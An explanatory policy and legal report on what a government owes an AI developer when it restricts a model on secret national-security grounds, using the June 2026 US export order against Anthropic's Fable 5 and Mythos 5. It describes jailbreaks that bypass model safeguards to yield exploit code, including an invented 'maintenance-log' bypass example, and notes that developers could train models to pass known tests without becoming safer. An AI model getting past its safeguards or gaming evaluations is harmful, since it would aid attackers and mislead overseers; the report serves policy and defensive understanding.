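# What a government must tell an AI developer when it restricts a model on secret national-security grounds

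## What there is to disclose when a government restricts an AI model

A government restricts an AI model when it stops or limits the model's release, export or use, by a formal order or by a request backed with pressure. Governments have begun to do this on national-security grounds while giving their reasons only in general terms or keeping them secret. The main example is the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. The developer of a restricted model has to obey at once, and may have to repair the model before selling it again. How much explanation the government owes the developer depends partly on law, much of it older than AI, and partly on what there is to explain.

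### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Most are large language models. A user types a request, and the model produces text, computer code or a series of actions on a computer. The model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, so many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights of their models, which are called open-weight models.

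A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers fix them and intruders exploit them. Developers therefore add safeguards to stop the model from giving harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the usual kinds: training the model to refuse malicious requests, monitoring conversations to catch harmful output before the user sees it, and finding and banning malicious users. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort requests and answers into allowed and blocked, do much of the monitoring. They sometimes block harmless material and allow harmful material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company calls this band a safety margin, and users notice it when the system refuses a reasonable request.

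A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic also describes a milder kind that reaches only into the safety margin, meaning behaviour the developer blocked out of caution.

Jailbreaks are common, but the effort they take varies widely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to a report that covers models up to October 2025. An expert jailbroke one system in ten minutes, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI found that the cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol,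 the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

Officials who tell a developer only that someone has jailbroken its model have therefore told it very little. The developer needs to know which behaviour the method unlocks, how reliably it works, and whether other models would do the same thing without a jailbreak. There is no agreed scale for measuring this, but Anthropic has drafted one with industry partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it serves, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A government might reasonably treat the first criterion with some caution, because it lets a developer discount whatever its rivals' models can already do.

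### How a government learns what the developer does not know

The US government's main tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) dates CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by that date in May, some of them on unreleased models. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

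Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, which is a sensible way to measure the model's underlying capabilities. But a result from such a version does not show what an ordinary customer could get from the product. If the government tells a developer the result but not which version produced it, the developer cannot tell whether the result applies to the product customers use.

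CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff were informally answering to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Developers therefore have less public material to help them work out how the government tests models.

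A worrying test result does not have to lead to a restriction. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check how well the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

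A government may also learn of a problem through intelligence. An agency might intercept messages in which a foreign military unit discusses a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The developer may well have traces of the same activity in its records, but it has no way of knowing which of many millions of conversations to check. Another company may also pass on a tip. Before the June 2026 order, by Anthropic's account, the government had become aware of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Evidence of that sort originates outside government and may contain no government secrets.

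### Classified information and export control

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret because its disclosure could damage national security. US officials classify it as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how grave the damage would be. To read it, a person needs a security clearance for that level and must need the material for their work. Officials may not simply hand a classified report to an engineer who has no clearance, even if the engineer built the model it concerns. They also withhold much on other grounds. In October 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to disclose any of the 30 records it had found on the government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. These included the seven-page framework itself, so secrecy can extend to the rules of a test as well as its results.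 According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the office withheld the framework under three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which cover classified information, information protected by a separate statute, and the government's internal deliberations and legal advice.

Under export control law, a government requires a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the system for items with both civilian and military uses. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a foreign customer who only sends prompts to a model receives any controlled technology. The department can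 also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. It has used these letters fairly regularly against sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, and it does not publish them, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. The June 2026 order was the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model, according to the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

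### The five things a developer can be told

Suppose that an invented company, Larkfield, sells a model called Tern, and that the government restricts it. Officials could tell Larkfield five different things.

| What officials could disclose | What the term means | In Larkfield's case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The statute or regulation under which the government acts | An export rule that lets the department require a licence by letter |
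| Stated concern | The general kind of harm that the government names | Foreign military intelligence could use Tern |
| Finding | The specific thing that the government believes about the model | Requests in the style of a maintenance log get past Tern's classifier, and Tern then writes working attack code for one brand of router |
| Evidence | The reports, test results or intelligence behind the finding | A government laboratory's record of 20 attempts on a named version of Tern, 14 of them successful |
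| Conditions for lifting | What the developer must do or show for the restriction to end | The laboratory repeats the test on a repaired Tern, and fewer than 1 attempt in 100 succeeds |

The letter Larkfield receives contains only the first two. Its lawyers can read the rule, apply for a licence and argue about how far the restriction extends, but its engineers have almost nothing to work with. The same stated concern would fit a jailbreak, a theft of the weights, a front company buying accounts for a foreign army, or the model's usefulness for translating intercepted messages, which no repair would remove. Each of these calls for different work. Larkfield could lose customers by tightening every safeguard it has, yet the maintenance-log trick might still succeed, and the company wouldn't know when it had done enough.

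If the department also discloses the finding, Larkfield's engineers can try the trick themselves. If it works, they can retrain the classifier. They may also discover that every rival model writes the same router code on request, which would give Larkfield an argument to put to the department. If the trick fails, Larkfield needs the evidence as well, because only the record of the laboratory's attempts can show why. The laboratory may have tested an old version of Tern or one without safeguards, or the engineers may be phrasing the requests badly.

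Members of Congress from both parties asked for much the same information after the June order. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked the Commerce Department to identify its legal authorities, the factual basis for its concern, the technical evaluations behind its decision and the criteria for withdrawing the licence requirement. They also asked whether the developer had received the facts and a chance to remedy the problem before the order.

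### What disclosure and secrecy each protect

Disclosure lets someone outside the government catch a mistake, as with Larkfield's old version, and it lets the developer fix real flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that the weak point is the lack of a safe and reliable way to tell them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute similarly think that programmes that reward people for reporting such flaws could help, much as they do for ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic reports that it trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding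 requests.

The argument that disclosure lets a developer repair its model is weaker for open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the developer can no longer patch a jailbreak once people have downloaded the weights. Telling the developer about a flaw may correct a false finding or improve its next model, but it will do little about the copies people already have.

But a detailed finding can reveal its source. If only six people in a foreign unit know a certain method, and American officials describe it to a company, the unit may work out that one of the six is talking or that someone is reading their messages. Test methods also need some protection. A developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them without making it any safer, and a test of dangerous skills may itself contain dangerous instructions. The UK AI Security Institute withholds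 the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. A jailbreak also puts the public at risk for as long as it works, because anyone can copy it. On Anthropic's draft scale, a method that is already public gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

These reasons do not all apply to the developer. Danger to the public is a reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but the developer is usually the party that can fix the flaw, so withholding the details from it only leaves the flaw open longer. The need to protect a source does apply to the developer, because a secret shared with a company's engineers may spread further. The worry about training to the test applies to the developer most of all. Much of the argument over a secret restriction is about whether the government's reason for secrecy applies to the developer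 or only to everyone else.

### Law, good practice and fairness

When a developer complains that the government gave it no reasons, the complaint may be about law, practice or fairness, and people often confuse the three.

In the United States, what officials must legally disclose depends on the legal power they use and on due process, the constitutional rule that government may not take liberty or property without fair procedure. If the export rule in Larkfield's case requires only notice that a licence is needed, the department's letter satisfies that rule even though the engineers cannot use it.

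Good practice concerns what officials should disclose for a restriction to achieve its purpose. Just Security argues that the Commerce Department could end speculation about the June order by publishing guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other models have similar weaknesses. This advice does not depend on a statute requiring such guidance. A call from the government's testers to the developer's engineers might serve the restriction's purpose just as well, even if it did not count as legal notice.

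Fairness concerns what the government owes a developer because the developer bears the loss, even when disclosure would not lead to any repair. The maker of an open-weight model has a business and a reputation at stake, so it has a fair claim to respond to a finding that may be false. Fairness also involves treating like cases alike, which is why Rep. Liccardo's office asked in its letter whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised the point days before the order. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models, together with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

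Fairness and good practice can conflict. A developer might fairly ask for evidence that a prudent official would refuse to release because the agency would lose its only source inside a foreign unit. A court would decide only whether the law allowed the refusal, so the developer could lose its case even if its complaint about fairness was sound.

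## The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5: who was told what, and when

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. The Commerce Department restricted both models that Friday and lifted the restriction eighteen days later. The written order gave Anthropic the legal basis and the stated concern, but officials told the company about the finding by telephone. The main evidence Anthropic had seen probably came from Amazon. The two sides disagree about what officials said in the calls, and most public information about the calls comes from unnamed people on one side or the other.

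| Date in June 2026 | Who told Anthropic | Form | What Anthropic learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June 12 | Amazon, it appears | Report | Likely evidence, though Anthropic could only infer that the order rested on it |
| June 12, about 1pm | Government officials | Telephone | A "national security threat" and a 90-minute deadline, by Anthropic's account |
| June 12, later calls | Senior officials | Telephone | The finding in outline: a method gets past Fable 5's safeguards |
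| June 12, 5:21pm | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Letter | Legal basis and stated concern |
| June 13 to 30 | Commerce and White House staff, including CAISI | Calls and meetings | More about the finding and evidence, and loose conditions for lifting |
| June 26 | Lutnick | Letter | Mythos 5 cleared for listed organisations |
| June 30 | Lutnick | Letter | Restriction lifted, with commitments that Anthropic must keep |

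### Before the order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to defend software. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to show their most capable models to the government first. Complying with the executive order is voluntary, and it does not require developers to get a licence.

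Anthropic and the administration disagree about what officials said before the release. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had notified the government several times and that the government did not object. Two days later, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic made the stronger claim that it had received explicit approval, though without a licensing system this may have been no more than an official's word. Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had made clear to the company that this release would be the order's first test.

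Officials had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, for a different reason. They had learned that a foreign organisation had access to Mythos, and the White House said that the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company revoked the access without any such threat.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, discovered the jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy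 also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Politico's reconstruction, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), gives a slightly different origin for the warning, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to a request for feedback.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak. If the other companies reported methods of their own, Anthropic may have been working on only one of several flaws.

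The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed users could strip away Fable 5's safeguards, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). A White House official told Politico that after this check the administration felt it had "proof".

### The calls on June 12

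The officials say they spent Friday trying to avoid an order. Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met in the morning, then tried to reach Amodei and were told he was at a wellness retreat. He later joined three calls with roughly half a dozen senior officials, who urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on the flaw. Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

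David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a similar account under his own name the next day. According to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had notified Anthropic of the jailbreak, and that Amodei had said it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it.

Anthropic and people close to it dispute nearly every part of this account. A spokesperson called the retreat story "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon, he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and Anthropic offered other senior leaders in the meantime. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Another person close to Anthropic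 told Politico that nobody had begged, or even asked, the company to work with the government. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything.

The two sides' accounts conflict less in places than their language suggests. A 90-minute deadline set at 1pm would have expired at 2:30pm, but the order arrived nearly three hours after that, so there was time for long conversations. Officials themselves say Amodei asked for more information, so he evidently did not think he had enough. But he also argued in the calls that the bypass was specific and less dangerous than a broad jailbreak, and he could hardly have argued that without some idea of what it was. Most likely, the first call included no details and Anthropic learned the outline of the finding later that afternoon.

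The two accounts contradict each other on whether officials offered Anthropic a chance to repair the model before the order. Herrera and Nolan describe a demand, with the 90-minute deadline, that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Almost no developer could retrain and test a safeguard in that time. Officials may have believed they were offering a choice, while the company understood it as an instruction to withdraw the models.

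A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House also acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the White House did not raise Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. If that suspicion did influence the decision, Anthropic spent the afternoon arguing about only one of the government's reasons, and a better classifier on Fable 5 would do nothing about a group that already had access to Mythos.

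### What the letter contained

Lutnick's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern Time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply.

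He cited two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows it to issue an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in countries such as China and Russia. Whether either provision covers remote access to a model is contested.

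Anthropic, Reuters and Bloomberg described this letter in ways that seem to conflict. That night, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Three days later, a Reuters reporter saw a copy. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

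All three descriptions can be true, because the stated concern closely follows the rule's wording. The department can use section 744.22(b) only where it sees a risk of diversion to military intelligence, so any letter under that section would have to name that risk, whatever the product. The letter therefore told Anthropic whom the government was worried about, but not what Fable 5 had done, who had demonstrated it, or how a foreign army would obtain the model.

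Anthropic's statement was accurate on this point but incomplete. It referred only to "national security authorities" and did not mention military intelligence, so a reader that night could easily have concluded that Lutnick had given no reason.

The letter also set no conditions for lifting the restriction. The licence requirement would apply "until further notice". Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but a licence would have allowed particular exports while the restriction stayed in place. To get one, Anthropic would presumably have had to show that the risk of diversion was acceptable, without knowing why the department thought it wasn't.

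As written, the order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm. Officials may have intended this. A reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, says Amodei told Lutnick that the ban on foreign use meant the company could not make the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the exchange is accurate, the letter described a narrower restriction than the real one, and Anthropic learned the real scope in conversation.

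In its statement that night, Anthropic wrote that the government had so far given it "only" verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. This was an inference, and Anthropic was already arguing in public that other models could do the same things. Even if it was right about the report, it might not have known what else the government held.

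### The talks in Washington

Over the weekend Lutnick held several calls with Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer and a co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of external affairs. Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Anthropic's group included Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Researchers from CAISI and staff from Cairncross's office represented the government, and Lutnick joined by telephone from the G7 summit in France. A source told Reuters that Cairncross took part, but a person briefed on the talks told WIRED that he did not.

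Three days after the order, the talks gave engineers a chance to discuss the finding with the government's own testers. Anthropic still argued that the concerns were overblown, and officials still believed that the bypass gave users access to Mythos's more powerful abilities. Herrera and Nolan report that the two sides had reached an impasse by Tuesday.

Part of the difficulty was that officials described the conditions for lifting in several different ways:

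- On June 12 an administration official told Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.
- On June 13 Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue, after which it would lift the control.
- After the June 15 meeting, a person briefed on the talks told WIRED that Fable 5's return would probably depend on Anthropic fully resolving the jailbreak concerns.
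- Press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite had officials insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass.

Anthropic could work on the flaw that Amazon had found, but it could do little to harden the government's own systems, and it believed that no developer could yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. One source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that even without a perfect fix, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. That condition was consistent with any of the versions above, so the engineers could not tell from it what to fix.

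The evidence became easier to discuss as the talks went on. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that it had spent the previous two weeks reviewing "the report and evidence" with the government, Amazon and other partners. In that time it retested the findings and trained a new classifier. It did not say whether "evidence" included the NSA's assessment or anything else from inside the government.

### The letters of June 26 and June 30

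Lutnick sent his second letter on June 26, this time to Brown, who had led the talks. Amodei had taken a hands-off role, which people familiar with the talks said helped reduce friction. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Annex A to the letter listed the organisations that could receive the model without a licence. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) puts their number at more than 100. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to Mythos 5.

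The letter did not change the restriction on Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time". He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but did not elaborate. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns. If the jailbreak was the only problem, it is odd that the department first cleared the model with fewer safeguards. That choice makes more sense if officials were also worried about who had access, because the list directly limits who can use the model.

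On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the restriction on both models. In a public post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the decision to the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and to its evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. He did not say what had changed. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

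According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic said the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting on the same letter for Reuters, add that the department reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments".

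Anthropic received the government's written list of expectations only when the restriction ended. The list covers the company's future conduct and gives no test that Fable 5 had to pass. A developer in the same position next year could not tell from the three letters what to repair.

### Who assessed the risk

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, gave the House Committee on Foreign Affairs the fullest public account from a named Commerce official. Politico reports that Kessler had joined some of the June 12 calls. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about reports that Jassy had raised concerns before the letter, which S&P Global (2026) reports he would neither confirm nor deny. He told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the danger of letting the model spread.

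When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that another part of the department handled assessments, citing CAISI, and that the government makes its own independent assessments of frontier models. His answer is compatible with the reports about Amazon, since a call can prompt an evaluation, but it is unclear which evaluation he meant. CAISI may have examined the bypass in the day or so between Jassy's warning and the letter. Kessler may also have meant government testing from before the release, in which case it is hard to see why officials did not object then. The anonymous officials had spoken of a check by the NSA, which is not part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account of CAISI's view, and it does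 not establish what CAISI thought on June 12.

Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. The government can therefore act within a day, which matters if a dangerous method is about to spread. However, no other department had to examine the finding and agree with it. People from the Treasury, the White House and the NSA were clearly involved, but joining an urgent call is a weaker check than a review in which a department can object on the record.

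Kessler also warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who ignore the executive order's process, and said that companies now know this. The warning gives developers more reason to take officials' informal requests seriously, even unexplained ones.

### What is still unpublished

The public knows the three Commerce letters mainly through reporters who saw copies. The Amazon report is not public either, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Her view is useful, but Anthropic chose to show her the report, and she did not have the NSA's assessment of it. That assessment, the evaluation Kessler described and the reports from the other five companies are also unpublished.

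The four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) who had asked for the factual basis of the order also asked, in their June 18 letter, when officials first contacted the developer and through what channel. A dated record of the calls would settle much of the dispute about June 12.

On August 3 five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that the government and Anthropic had negotiated their resolution "outside of public view". They asked how a company can rebut a finding, and how officials will tell apart an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the developer can fix, and a capability that poses an unacceptable risk. They also asked how the administration keeps records when it tells a company, formally or informally, to modify a model. In June, officials conveyed the finding by telephone and discussed the repair in meetings, so unless someone took notes, there may be no written record of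 what the government asked Anthropic to do.

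## Choosing the legal power: what notice each US route requires

American officials who want to restrict a model can use one of several legal powers or simply ask the developer to hold back. What the developer is entitled to learn depends mostly on that choice. Under one power, the Commerce Department can send a letter that takes effect the same day and leaves out the finding behind it. Under another, the department must explain the facts in writing and allow 30 days for a response before it bans anything. Officials can usually disclose more than the minimum each power requires.

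| Route | Who decides | When the developer hears | Reasons in writing | What officials may withhold | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Commerce Department | As the restriction starts | The risk named in the rule | Everything else | None |
| Licence denial | Commerce Department, after other departments' review | Before the denial is final | Legal basis and specific considerations | Considerations too sensitive to disclose | 20 days |
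| Supply-chain rules | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other agencies | Before the ban | An explanation and its factual basis | All classified information | 30 days, with up to 30 more |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Secretary of Defense, the Army, the Navy or the Air Force | No set time | A determination, which may be classified | Nearly everything | None |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Head of the purchasing agency | Normally before, but afterwards in urgent cases | Notice of the basis | Information too sensitive to disclose | 30 days |
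| Executive Order 14409 | Director of the NSA | No set time | None | Everything | None |

### A letter that takes effect at once

The June 12 letter cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations. This section lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence because of the risk of diversion to military intelligence. The bureau can instead publish the requirement in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The section doesn't require the bureau to warn the company first, explain how it judged the risk or consider a reply.

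Officials could use the section's definitions to write a more informative letter. Specifying the end user or the end use would help the developer work out what kind of problem it had. A "military-intelligence end user" is any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a listed country's armed services, and the rule names several, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. If officials named one of these, the developer's security staff would at least know whose activity to look for. "Military-intelligence end use" is narrower than it sounds, covering work such as producing, operating or repairing items on specified military lists in support of one of those organisations. An army unit that used a model only to translate intercepted messages might fall outside that definition, although the unit would still count as an end user.

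The department's other ground, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, may involve a public process. In their June 18 letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process they say the Act requires before officials identify a technology as emerging. If they are right, a private letter alone cannot satisfy the requirement. The department could answer that the power covers interim controls, which would be of little use if officials had to finish a public process first.

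The use of private letters also drew criticism at Kessler's hearing in July. According to S&P Global, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

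A public rule is possible even for a new technology. Mayer Brown suggests that once the department has identified the technical features that worry it, it could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the export list. Every developer could then see the threshold. However, publishing a control would take longer than sending a letter, and an adversary might learn from the threshold which abilities the government considers dangerous.

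### What a licence application can bring out

A company that receives an is-informed letter can apply for a licence, and applying gives it procedural rights that the letter does not. The March 2026 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out the steps.

Within nine days of registering an application, the bureau must approve it, return it, refer it to other departments or announce that it intends to deny it. Those departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation it relies on. If a department misses the deadline, the bureau treats it as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee, and the applicant can present information in person at an open session.

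If the bureau decides to deny the licence, it must write to the applicant within five days. The notice must include:

- the statutory and regulatory basis;
- the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security and foreign policy allow;
- any changes to the application that would lead the bureau to reconsider;
- the name of an official who can discuss the case, and how to appeal.

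The company then has 20 days to respond. Unless the bureau tells it otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice.

Only the second item has a national-security exception, so as the rule is written, the bureau may keep its finding secret but must still say what change, if any, would make a difference. That is close to stating the conditions for lifting the restriction, which Anthropic never received in writing while the restriction lasted. But the bureau can answer that no change would be enough, and the notice covers the exports in the application, not the letter that made a licence necessary.

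Applying under section 744.22 is also hard. The bureau reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, and the applicant must include "all known information" about the military-intelligence use or user. A developer will have little to include if officials have told it nothing about the suspected diversion. The bureau has 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, and several kinds of delay do not count toward that limit. If Anthropic had registered an application on June 15, the bureau could have taken until mid-September to answer, long after the restriction had ended. The bureau can also revoke a licence without notice after granting it.

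### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Both the letter and the licence require something to export. If an engineer in Toronto sends a prompt to a model running in Virginia and gets code back, the model's weights have not moved. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control in such a case: the weights, the content of the answers, and access to the running model.

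Export law fits a model's weights best, but a rule that covered only the weights would not affect ordinary customers. It would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw. The argument for controlling the model's answers is weaker but plausible. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so working attack code might qualify if it served a controlled cyber tool. Controlling all access to the model is the hardest to justify. Rozenshtein thinks the department would have to defend it as a precaution, arguing that the developer's safeguards cannot reliably stop the dangerous answers.

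However, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, those opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about a power an agency may already have.

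In the government's favour, section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the export regulations, so the department did not need to put Fable 5 on its control list first. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, has sued over the order, arguing in part that it exceeds the department's authority.

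What counts as the export also affects disclosure. If the controlled export is a dangerous answer from the model, the department has to work out which answers are dangerous and which controlled item they would help someone build or use. A developer could use that description to repair its model. If access itself is the export, officials need not identify any dangerous answers. The June 12 letter treated access as the export and did not identify any controlled item that the models would help to develop, produce or use.

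### The supply-chain rules used against Kaspersky

The Commerce Department can also ban technology that foreign adversaries might exploit, under rules that begin at *§ 791.100*. These rules require the department to give a company far more notice, but they apply only to technology from suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The department could use them against a Chinese developer's model, but not an ordinary American company's.

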